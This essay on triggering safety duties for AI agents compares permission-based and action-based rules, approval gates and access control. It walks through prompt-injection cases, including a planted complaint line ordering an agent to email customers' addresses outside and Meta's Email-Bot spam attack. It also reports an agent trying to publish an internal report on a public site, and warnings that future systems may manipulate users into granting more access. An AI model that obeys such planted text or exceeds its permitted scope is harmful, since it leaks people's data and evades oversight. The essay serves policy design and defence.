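# Should Safety Obligations for AI Agents Follow Their Permissions or Their Actions?

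## What an agent can reach, what it does, and what sets off a duty

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, to plan and take several steps towards a goal with tools. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can change things outside the conversation, such as a row in a database, a customer's inbox or a bank balance. Governments and companies have therefore begun to attach safety obligations to agents, such as tests before release, human approval of risky steps and reports after accidents. Each obligation needs a trigger, which could be what the agent can access, what it does at a given moment, the kind of business it works in, or how it performs in tests. The same software can face very different rules depending on the trigger.

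### How an agent works

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. A tool is outside software that the agent can operate, such as a database, email service or payment system. A credential gives the agent access to a tool. It is often a token, a string of characters that an account's owner can issue and later withdraw. Many agents find and operate their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to other software. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that MCP relies on OAuth, an existing web standard for issuing such tokens.

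The model produces text and cannot by itself send an email or move money. To use a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, attaches the credential, runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces another request or a final answer. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe this as a simple loop that alternates calls to the model with calls to tools. *Building effective agents*, by the developer Simon Willison, quotes Anthropic's advice that the agent should check its progress against real results at each step, that it can pause for a person at checkpoints, and that a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, keeps it under control.

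A tool call is a single request by an agent to outside software. Ordinary software handles the request before anything happens, so it can check the request and refuse it. An enforcement point is a place in a system where software can check and refuse requests in this way.

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. The shop is invented, but agents of this kind are in use: Shazal and Koen (2026), in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, report that retailers, travel companies and telecoms providers run commerce agents built on Claude in production. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, looks up the returns policy, issues a refund and emails a confirmation, which makes four tool calls. Over a day it makes 12,000:

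| Tool call | Number per day |
| --- | --- |
| Database reads | 10,600 |
| Emails to customers | 1,000 |
| Refunds | 400 (20 of them above $500) |
| Total | 12,000 |

Nearly nine calls in ten only read something. A refund above $500 comes up once in every 600 calls.

The agent also reads customers' messages, which anyone can send. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. For example, a complaint about a kettle might include a line telling the agent to email fifty other customers' addresses to an outside account. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, describe such a line as data attempting to act as authority. They also cite recent work arguing that agents may always be vulnerable to these attacks, so rule-makers should probably not rely on better models to solve the problem.

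### Permission, reach, action and autonomy

A permission lets an agent use a given tool, account or set of data in a given way. Examples are "may issue refunds through the payment system" and "may read the orders database". One of the first things any assessor checks is whether a permission allows reading or writing. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, defines an agent's "action-space" as the range of actions it can take, including the transactions it can execute. Under the framework, the tools the agent may use and its permissions on those tools determine that range.

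An action is what the agent does in one or more tool calls, such as refunding $640 on a particular order to a particular card. The permission leaves most of these details open. Wei and Xiong point out that permission to send mail does not determine which messages the agent sends. This matters less in conventional software, because a programmer has fixed in advance which requests the program will make. An agent's requests follow from a plan it forms and revises as it works, and two plans can reach the same goal with very different consequences. Wei and Xiong give the example of a report that an agent could draft locally from approved records or produce by sending the same records to an outside analysis service.

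This unpredictability makes it harder to apply least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, which computer scientists formalised in the 1970s. Booth and colleagues pose an open question for industry about how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable when it goes live.

Effective reach is everything an agent can in fact read or change, which may exceed its written permissions. Parkinson and colleagues call nearly the same thing "effective authority". They define it as the operations the agent can cause the system to perform at a given time, and the resources it can perform each one on, whether directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. Their running example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. A user asks it to summarise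 the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user has logged it in with a broad, older type of token, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and they work on every repository the user can access.

A list of tools is therefore a poor guide to reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts credentials, file permissions, network routes, delegated tokens and any service that will act on the agent's behalf. Other agents count too. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. People can also gain reach through an agent. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare describes a worker with access to patient records who builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no such access,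 but who can now get the records by asking the agent. In the shop, the equivalent might be a database login that someone created for order look-ups but that also opens the staff payroll.

The distinction is older than language models. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) traces it to the computer scientist Mark Miller, who used "permission" for the right to use an object directly and "authority" for the ability to set it in motion indirectly. "Authority" now has several meanings. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, uses it for the permissions an organisation has granted. IMDA's "action-space" is also closer to the written permissions than to effective reach. But permissions and reach are nearly the same for a computer-use agent, which operates a screen, mouse and browser and can therefore do whatever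 a person at that computer could do.

Autonomy is another separate matter. IMDA defines it as the degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal, and ties it to the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement. That involvement ranges from a person approving every step to someone possibly auditing the work after the agent finishes. The shop could change its agent's autonomy without changing the agent's refund permission, by adding or removing a clerk who has to click "approve". The World Economic Forum (2025) also separates autonomy from authority. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and low authority, so its freedom of movement matters little. A personal assistant that works across someone's accounts needs much more scrutiny.

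Actions also differ in reversibility, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo them. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong hour can rebook it. The shop can perhaps recover a mistaken refund, though only after an awkward exchange with the customer. Once the agent has emailed an address to a stranger, the shop cannot get it back, and withdrawing the agent's access to the database does not remove the stranger's copy.

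### Trigger and obligation

A trigger is the fact that brings an obligation into force, and the obligation is what someone must then do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very similar to the shop. A customer-service agent receives a query, looks the customer up, logs the conversation and sends a confirmation. The name, order number and payment details are personal data, which triggers the EU's data-protection law. The obligations are to have a lawful basis for the processing, use the data only for the stated purpose, keep personal data in the logs to a minimum and, if the agent systematically profiles people, carry out an impact assessment.

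One obligation can have several triggers. In the World Economic Forum playbook, an agent needs a written authorization record once it begins to interact with a company's enterprise systems, operate across teams, or produce "consequential events", meaning outputs with significant legal, financial, security or similar impact. The shop's agent would need the record from its first day.

A rule has a trigger and an obligation, and people can easily attack one when they object to the other. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every call made by any agent with payment access. The complaint that this would overwhelm a shop's staff is an objection to the obligation, which is approval. Payment access could still trigger a duty to keep logs, which would add little work for the staff.

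Obligations also apply at different times. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to register it in an EU database before placing it on the market, and to report serious incidents afterwards if it can establish a causal link to the system. The EU has postponed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Between registration and incident reporting, IMDA recommends human approval when an agent is about to take a step such as making a payment, sending a communication or permanently deleting data.

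Another question is who owes the duty. The AI Act distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer, who uses the system under its own authority. IMDA's account of the supply chain adds tool suppliers and end users. In the shop's case, the parties are the developer of the language model, the firm that built the agent, the payment company, the shop, and the support staff who work alongside the agent.

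These parties know and control different things. The model's developer can test the model thoroughly but, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue, cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines it with particular tools in a particular setting. The payment company can refuse any refund above a cap, whatever text the model produced. The shop knows which customers complain, and its staff can report faults. A single trigger can therefore put a different duty on each of them. Duties can also move from one party to another. Under the amended AI Act, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's role. The original provider must then help that firm comply, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system that way.

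### Four candidate triggers

- With a permission trigger, the duty begins when someone grants the agent a certain kind of access, whether or not the agent ever uses it. The shop would owe the duty from the day it connected the payment system.
- With an action trigger, the duty begins when the agent attempts a certain kind of tool call. The shop might owe it for the 20 daily refunds above $500 and for none of the database reads.
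- With a regulated-activity trigger, the duty begins when the agent does work that the law already governs, such as giving credit or screening job applicants. Nannini and colleagues place ordinary customer service under transparency and data-protection rules, and move it into the AI Act's high-risk class if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions.
- With a test-result trigger, the duty begins when an evaluation shows that the agent, or the model inside it, has a dangerous ability or fails too often. The shop's duty might begin if planted messages produced wrongful refunds in more than an agreed share of trials.

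Existing laws also base duties on other facts. The AI Act's extra rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a proxy for capability. Recent laws in California and New York cover only large developers. Neither approach distinguishes a shop whose agent can issue refunds from one whose agent runs the same model but cannot, although Gardhouse and colleagues attribute much of an agent's risk to its tools, permissions and surroundings.

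### Precision, coverage and enforceability

Precision and coverage help in comparing the candidate triggers. Precision is the share of the cases a trigger catches that are actually dangerous. Coverage is the share of all dangerous cases that it catches. A rule that stopped all 12,000 of the shop's daily calls for review would have perfect coverage but very low precision, while a very narrow rule could easily have high precision and low coverage.

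Both measures depend on what counts as a case. A permission trigger sorts agents, while an action trigger sorts tool calls. Even if each is right about half of what it flags, the rules are not equally good, because a false alarm about an agent may require only one review at launch, while false alarms about calls recur every day and each require a review. Both measures also need a fixed definition of "dangerous". A workable one is that the agent or call would cause serious harm if nobody intervened, which excludes a $600 refund that the customer was owed.

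An obligation is enforceable if someone can tell that its trigger has occurred and then ensure compliance. Enforcing a duty at the moment of action requires a checkpoint that the agent's call cannot bypass and a fact that software can read there. For example, a payment company's interface receives the amount of a refund as a number and can hold the call until a person approves it. An email that discloses another customer's address has the same format as a harmless one, so the mail service can't distinguish them by format.

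## The case for attaching duties to permissions

An agent's permission to send email is easier to spot than an email that leaks a customer's address. Before a shop's agent goes live, someone has to connect it to the mail service and decide whether it may write to any address or only to the one on the order. That decision leaves a record, and a rule can attach a duty to the permission from that day.

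One reason to attach duties to permissions is that the duties then start when access is granted, before any harm, while it is still easy to test or redesign the agent. The grant is also usually a written setting, so an auditor can read it without knowing how the model reasons. If the surrounding software enforces a permission, it also limits the damage the agent can do. An agent with read-only access to the orders database might misread an order or leak it through another tool, but it cannot delete the order, even if a customer tells it to.

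Permissions sometimes limit the possible loss to a known amount. Suppose the payment company gives the shop's agent a credential that allows no refund above $500 and no more than $30,000 of refunds a day. An attacker who completely controls the agent can steal at most $30,000 a day through that credential. The shop can work this out without predicting what the attacker will write or how the model will respond. Figures on the model's reliability don't provide such a limit, because even if the agent pays out wrongly on only one ordinary message in 10,000, an attacker can search for a message that works and send it repeatedly.

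### How access control works

The underlying ideas date from when many people began to share one computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles and much of the vocabulary.

An access decision involves a subject, an object and a right. The subject is the person or program that makes the request. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability. The object is the thing requested, such as a file or a payment account. The right is a form of access to the object, such as reading or writing. In "The shop's agent may read the orders database", the agent is the subject, the database is the object and reading is the right. When a request arrives, software looks for an entry that gives the subject that right to the object, and refuses the request if it finds none.

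Saltzer and Schroeder call refusal by default a "fail-safe default" and credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. The alternative, listing what a program may not do, requires the designer to anticipate everything that should be forbidden. If the shop forgets to list a permission, the agent fails at some task and a customer complains, but a forgotten prohibition leaves the agent with an extra power that may go unnoticed for years.

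A system can store these entries as a list kept with each object, naming everyone who has access to it, or as unforgeable tickets given to each subject. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a ticket a "capability". An object's owner can look up who is on the list but may not know who holds a ticket. The tokens that agents carry work much like tickets.

Listing every right for every person takes a lot of work, so organisations often use role-based access, in which an administrator gives a set of rights to a job and then assigns people to the job. Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example shows why jobs need different rights. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right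 level of management. The shop could put its software agent in a "refund assistant" role, but it should probably not reuse the role it wrote for human clerks, which may include rights the software never needs, such as viewing sales reports.

A scoped token is a credential with limits. It might allow its holder to read the orders table, and nothing else, for one hour. The service that receives the token checks those limits on every call. Limits can also be finer. Saltzer and Schroeder imagine a file that can be opened only on weekdays between nine and four, one that reveals only the average of its contents, and one that can be changed only if two users agree. In 1975 only a few of the most advanced systems attempted such controls. The $500 cap on refunds is a modern equivalent. Permissions this detailed start to overlap with action triggers, since a credential that requires a second person's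 agreement for each refund above $500 has much the same effect as a rule about large refunds.

Least privilege, another of the eight principles, limits the damage from an accident, an error or an attack. It also gives an assessor a simple way to check each permission, which is to ask what task needs it. The shop's agent only reads the orders database, so no task should justify letting it change orders. The check is harder for agents whose tasks vary from day to day, an open problem that Booth and colleagues raise.

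Access control is limited because computer systems rarely keep control over information after releasing it, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out. Their example is income data that a taxpayer gives to an adviser, who might pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Similarly, once an agent has read a customer's address, the database permission no longer protects it, and only the limits on the agent's other tools still do. Companies that sell agents also recognise that access is a coarse control. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may open a system without establishing "which specific actions are authorized".

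### Limits that do not depend on understanding the model

Another advantage of permissions is that policymakers can use them while researchers still disagree about what models can do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make this argument in their *Loss of Control Playbook*, a guide for policymakers from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They use "loss of control" to mean events in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system, and they concentrate on those that do great damage and are very costly or impossible to contain.

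They accept that the ideal framework would build on a system's capabilities (what it can do under the best conditions) and propensities (what it tends to do in real use). But they find no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, at what level each becomes dangerous, or how to account for their combined effect. They therefore focus on the model's deployment context, affordances and permissions, which lie outside the model and can be settled now by the people deploying it.

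An AI system's deployment context includes both its environment and its use. A system that transcribes old documents in a military archive and one that helps select targets are both in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in what the Playbook calls a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues' initial list of settings that can be high-stakes includes critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They recommend that policymakers decide whether a deployment is high-stakes, then examine how a failure could spread through connected systems, for example by having a team deliberately attack the system. They would reject some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of the benefits or safeguards.

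An AI system's affordances are the resources and opportunities its surroundings give it to affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task needs each affordance, then considering every action it could enable and limiting it as far as feasible. Some affordances lead to others. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials could give itself more computing power or wider access.

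The Playbook defines permissions as authorisations to use those affordances. A system might be able to reach a social media site and read posts without having permission to publish. It might also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so the permission has no effect until someone connects it. The Playbook recommends least privilege, and weighing the benefits of a wider permission against the loss of human oversight. For instance, permission to run any code on a machine lets the system act without its user's knowledge. The Playbook also warns that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances or permissions.

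Stix and colleagues argue from logic rather than measurement. A system that cannot send email cannot send a harmful one. That is hard to dispute, but a regulator cannot use it to decide how much access is too much, and the Playbook sets no numerical threshold. The framework considers the setting as well as permissions, so the same right to send commands would get much closer attention at an electricity company than at a shop that sells kettles.

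### Combinations of permissions

Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss the danger of combining them. An agent that reads strangers' messages is harmless if it knows no secrets and can't take any action. An agent with access to private data is fairly safe if nobody hostile can influence it. The danger arises when the same agent reads strangers' messages, has access to private data, and can act on the outside world.

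Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Its inspirations include a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project, and Simon Willison's idea of a "lethal trifecta". The rule counts whether an agent can:

- process untrustworthy inputs (A);
- access sensitive systems or private data (B);
- change state, meaning alter something in a system, or communicate externally (C).

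Meta's engineers hold that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. A new session starts with nothing from the old one in the model's input. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

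Meta explains the rule with an invented assistant called Email-Bot. An attacker sends a spam email containing hidden instructions to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them. The attack works only if Email-Bot reads the spam, reaches the inbox and sends a message, in that order, so removing any one step defeats it. Email-Bot could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no real data. It could also send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

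The shop's agent has all three properties. It reads messages that anyone can send, can open customer records and the payment system, and issues refunds and sends emails. Under Meta's rule it needs supervision from the start, even if it has never made a mistake. The simplest form of supervision is for a clerk to approve its 1,000 emails and 400 refunds each day, which at 30 seconds each would take nearly twelve hours. The shop would probably rather remove a property:

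| Property removed | Change to the shop's agent | What the shop gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy inputs | Customers choose an order and a reason from menus | Customers cannot describe a problem in their own words |
| Sensitive access | The agent sees only public information, such as the returns policy | It cannot deal with anyone's order |
| Outside action | The agent drafts emails and refunds, and a clerk sends them | Most of the saving in labour |

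Narrower permissions may do nearly as well. If the database returns only the records of the customer who has signed in, a message telling the agent to send out fifty other customers' addresses by email fails because the agent cannot look them up. The agent still handles private data, but attackers can obtain only what they already know. This seems to fit the spirit of the rule, since Meta tells designers to focus on breaking the path from untrusted input through sensitive access to outside action.

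Refunds are harder, because an attacker may want money rather than data. The shop could validate them with ordinary software that checks that each refund goes to the original card and does not exceed the price paid. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle would pass both checks, but might well fool a clerk too, and the credential's daily limit still caps the total loss.

Meta presents the rule only as a way to avoid the worst results of prompt injection, and lists agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems it does not solve. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems (the ones that run a company's live services) but reads only vetted data. This agent satisfies the rule, yet could still break those systems by accident. A user can also approve a dangerous step without reading it. Meta therefore describes the rule as a supplement to least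 privilege, and a regulator who used it as the only trigger for safety obligations would miss risks like these.

In October 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), gave the public very similar advice. Its *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a ten-point guide for people who let software manage their calendars or make purchases, advises against combining strangers' content, access to private information and the power to act in one task. Its example of a request to avoid is "Summarise my new emails and reply to all of them". The guide advises people who need the combination to make the agent ask for confirmation before any outward step, such as sending, sharing or paying. The AEPD's reasoning is also close to Meta's, namely that no measure eliminates the risk of hidden instructions, so the best protection is to limit what a deceived agent can do.

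The AEPD's guide tells people to grant access rather than "blank cheques". Where a service offers the choice, users should let the agent read data but require approval before it changes or deletes anything, and should give it access to one folder or calendar instead of a whole account. If the service offers no such limits, users should consider whether the task justifies connecting the agent at all. The AEPD also distinguishes permissions from instructions. Telling an agent in its prompt not to spend more than €50 guides it, but does not replace a permission or confirmation that the service enforces.

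This advice to individuals creates no new legal duty, although the AEPD reminds them that they may be responsible for actions they allowed an agent to carry out. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) had already addressed organisations in February. According to the law firm Letslaw's summary, *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, it includes a "rule of 2" that warns against combining uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action.

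### Possession as a trigger in law

One objection is that access alone harms nobody. The shop's agent could hold its refund permission for years without issuing a wrongful refund, and a duty that began on the first day would have cost money without preventing any harm.

US law accepts the burden of regulating laboratories that merely hold dangerous pathogens. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* bars a laboratory from possessing, using or transferring a "select agent" without a certificate of registration. Select agents are biological agents and toxins that the government considers a potentially severe threat to public health and safety. The list has 44 entries, including Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes plague. A laboratory must therefore register even if it keeps a listed virus in a locked freezer and never touches it.

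A registered laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official, whom the government approves after the Attorney General has assessed the security risk. The laboratory must also write a security plan, and the official must ensure that inspections take place every year. Each person with access needs individual approval. These duties apply even while the laboratory has none of the listed material on site.

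The definition of access is also broad, covering anyone who possesses the material or has the "ability to gain possession" of it. A technician with the only key to the freezer would presumably qualify without ever opening it. The equivalent for software is what it can actually reach, which is harder for a regulator to establish than its permissions on paper.

These rules still take a laboratory's activities into account. A certificate covers one location, named biological agents and specific activities, and the security plan must consider the intended use. A clinical laboratory that finds certain listed pathogens in a patient's sample need not register if it secures and reports the material and, normally, transfers or destroys it within seven days. The rules also exclude small amounts of toxins, with limits that vary by toxin. A principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project,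 can hold up to 1,000 mg of ricin outside the scheme but only 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin, as long as any transfer follows certain checks. A rule for AI agents could set a similar threshold, exempting a credential that can refund $300 a day and covering one that can refund $30,000.

The precedent answers the objection best where harm is severe and irreversible. A duty that starts with misuse comes too late once a virus has escaped or a medical record has leaked, though this is much less true of a mistaken refund. In one respect, the case for early duties is stronger for software agents than for stored viruses. A thief has to get into the building to use a vial, but anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to use its permissions. An unused permission is therefore already a risk if the agent reads messages from strangers.

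The comparison is weaker on scale, because few laboratories need Ebola virus but many useful agents need to send email or change a record. Even the short list of pathogens seems to have strained the system. The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) records that the agencies issued interim rules in December 2002, then amended them in November 2003 to allow provisional registration and access, which suggests that full checks were taking longer than planned. Registering every agent that can send email would be a far greater strain. For common permissions, a regulator would need to impose a much lighter duty, such as keeping a log, and could reserve registration for rare and dangerous access.

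### Permissions that grow after approval

A permission trigger can also fail through neglect. Suppose an assessor approves the shop's agent in January, when it can only answer questions about returns. In March a manager connects the payment system so that the agent can issue refunds. In June someone connects the supplier accounts to help with a late delivery and forgets to disconnect them. Each addition is small and sensible, but the January assessment no longer covers everything the agent can do.

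Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to widen AI systems' access, because limits make a system less useful and owners will gain more from lifting them as systems improve. The Playbook therefore calls for a new assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. Stix and colleagues doubt that these limits will hold in the longer term, partly because of commercial pressure and partly because future systems may persuade people to grant more access or find ways around the limits.

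The select agent rules deal with growth by imposing duties both when something changes and after a set time. A laboratory must apply for and receive approval before it adds a pathogen or changes its activities. Registration lasts at most three years, as does each person's approval for access. Security plans must also cover changes to locks and access permissions when staff change. A laboratory therefore loses its authorisation if it doesn't renew it, whereas an AI agent's permissions often last until someone removes them.

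The AEPD's guide applies some of the same ideas to everyday software. It advises users to review their connected services periodically and whenever the assistant or an app gains new functions, and to disconnect anything they no longer use. It also advises users not to choose "always allow" unless a standing authorisation is necessary and they understand its scope. Europa Press put this advice in its headline, *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). Hennis (2026) notes in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* that the guide's tenth recommendation is to learn how to stop an agent and revoke its access before needing to do so.

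Revoking access also has drawbacks. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who withdraws a user's access to a file while the user is working on it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting access at once may badly disrupt the work. An agent that loses its payment credential halfway through a batch of refunds could leave some customers with a confirmation email and no money. Short-lived tokens can cause a similar problem if they expire mid-task.

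Requiring approval for every change would probably backfire. Laboratories rarely add a pathogen, but companies can connect a new tool to an agent in minutes, and the AEPD warns people against accepting every permission out of fatigue. A manager who faces a week's wait for each addition also has a reason to ask for broad access at the start. Meta's three properties offer one way to choose which changes need a review. If an agent already reads strangers' messages and sends replies, connecting it to customer records would give it the dangerous combination of all three, so someone should assess it again. A log entry would be enough for a connection to a public weather service, which doesn't add the third property.

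## The case for attaching duties to single actions

An agent uses the same permission to issue a refund that a customer is owed and one caused by a planted message, so a rule based on permissions cannot distinguish between them. Under a rule based on actions, the duty begins later, when the agent attempts a particular refund and software can read the amount, the order and the card.

The basic argument for imposing duties only when an agent takes a particular action is that harm comes from what the agent does, and such duties need not apply to harmless database reads.

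A second argument is that the same permission can serve harmless and harmful ends. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a Google system that checks agents' tool calls, and give the example of a tool that sends money. An assistant needs the tool when its user asks it to refund the person who paid them last week. If the same user asks for a summary of their inbox, any payment is theft or a mistake. A fixed rule that allows the tool would leave the user exposed to theft during the inbox summary, while one that forbids it would prevent the refund.

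A similar problem arises in programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent, points out that the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. In one incident inside the company, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check on that second attempt stopped it.

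The third argument is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do. IMDA accepts that agents' autonomy and changing surroundings make it hard to test all possible outcomes before deployment. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that a task may need a few steps or thousands. An agent with ten tools that makes six calls can produce a million different sequences, not counting differences in the values it passes to the tools.

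### The argument on Futurium

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium, applies this reasoning to EU law. It is a contributor's view, not the Commission's. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while those systems are in use. The post argues that companies often try to settle this at deployment by validating a model, installing a dashboard and writing a playbook. That may suit a classifier that labels documents, but an agent creates risk with each tool call, so the post concludes that deployers need evidence of oversight for each consequential action.

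Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call on its own would pass any reasonable test before deployment. But the three calls in sequence are a textbook pattern for stealing data, and no risk label on the model would reveal it.

According to the post, the evidence should include a record of the decision to permit each consequential action, send it to a person or deny it, along with the reason. A risk score should come with a range, because a score of 0.4 is less certain if the true figure could lie from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it lies between 0.35 and 0.45. The log should make tampering evident, and the company should keep recalibrating its risk estimates as tools and users change.

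Remy Wehrung commented that the post started too late, and that the more fundamental question is why someone granted the three permissions together. Wehrung also warned that clearing every call in advance could become a "Turing police", and noted that nobody regulates banks by reviewing each employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, replied that banks do score every transaction in real time and pass a small fraction to human reviewers. Sirkkavaara also argued that outsiders cannot check a company's reasons for granting permissions unless they can see what the agent did with those permissions.

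That last point is probably the best one in the exchange, since it gives even someone who prefers permission triggers a use for action records. The legal claim is weaker. *Article 14 at runtime* concedes that the AI Act prescribes no technical architecture, and it asks readers whether the bodies that assess compliance want records per action, per session or per day. It also promotes an open-source tool that produces such records.

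### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is an enforcement point that sorts calls before they take effect. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a refund of $640. The software around the model intercepts the request before attaching the payment credential. It identifies the tool, reads the values, and classifies the call by how much damage it could do and how easily someone could undo it. Following a table written in advance, the software then allows the call, allows it with a log entry, holds it for a person to review, or refuses it and tells the agent why.

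For the shop, the table might look like this:

| Proposed call | Possible damage | Can the shop undo it? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the returns policy | None | Nothing to undo | Allow |
| Refund $40 to the card that paid | Small | Perhaps, with the customer's help | Allow and log |
| Refund $640 to the card that paid | Moderate | Perhaps, with the customer's help | Hold for a clerk |
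| Refund $640 to a different card | Moderate, and probably fraud | Unlikely | Refuse |

Researchers have proposed several ways to assign the classes. *CASEL* (2026) estimates a call's risk by multiplying a probability by a consequence. The consequence starts from a fixed severity for the tool, based for example on whether it can write data or transfer value, and rises with the number of records or the amount of money. *CASEL* separately sorts calls by reversibility into read, reversible, compensable and irreversible, and the class determines which safeguards are available. Human approval applies to the last two classes, and a trial run in an isolated copy of the system is never an option for an irreversible commitment.

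*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions by how reversible they are, whether they affect anyone besides the user, and whether they give another party standing access. The last two measures matter for an action such as sharing a folder with a stranger, which takes one click to reverse but may expose everything in the folder first.

Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for disclosures to outsiders and calls that the software doesn't recognise. An action counts as exactly reversible (R1) only if the system holds a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. R2 allows a small, agreed difference between the old state and the restored one.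 By default, the software requests approval for actions classed R2 or higher.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 real tools, placing 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of the 148 tools that received a rating, 75 matched the draft and 67 were rated higher. Many disagreements were about whether to count an incidental notification as a disclosure, or who would have to carry out the recovery. This was not an independent test, but it suggests that a law requiring approval for "irreversible actions" would need a detailed definition or a published list.

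The class can also depend on the values in the call. A database command that begins with SELECT normally reads data, but it may call a function that changes something. The safer approach is to give each tool the class of its most serious effect, and lower that class only for forms of the call that someone has examined.

IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes and irreversible steps, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also recommends refusing by default when the human supervisor is unreachable or when the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval rule covers.

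Whether a duty follows each action depends heavily on how long an approval lasts. IMDA describes the default rules in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Reading files needs no approval, approval to edit files lasts for one session, and approval to run a command can last permanently for that project or command. A permanent approval is nearly the same as a permission, so the duty stops following the action once the first approval is given. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring commands for signs of tampering. For example, if a developer has approved a command that fetches documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file, the software can ask for approval again.

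### Three tiers of IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells business automation, applied this kind of sorting to its own IT support. It replaced its ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request, rates its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. According to IMDA's case study, the switch took 45 days and cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year.

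Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions:

- If the agent gets this wrong, how bad is it?
- Can someone undo the action?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | The agent proposes a fix and the user confirms it or objects. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
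| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | The agent investigates and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer must approve it before anything runs |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | The agent does not touch these |

Out of every 1,000 tickets, engineers therefore approve 300 fixes and handle 100 tickets themselves. A reviewer sees one of the other 600 only if it falls into the audit sample. The agent records how it classified each of these 600 tickets and how confident it was, so the reviewer has something to check.

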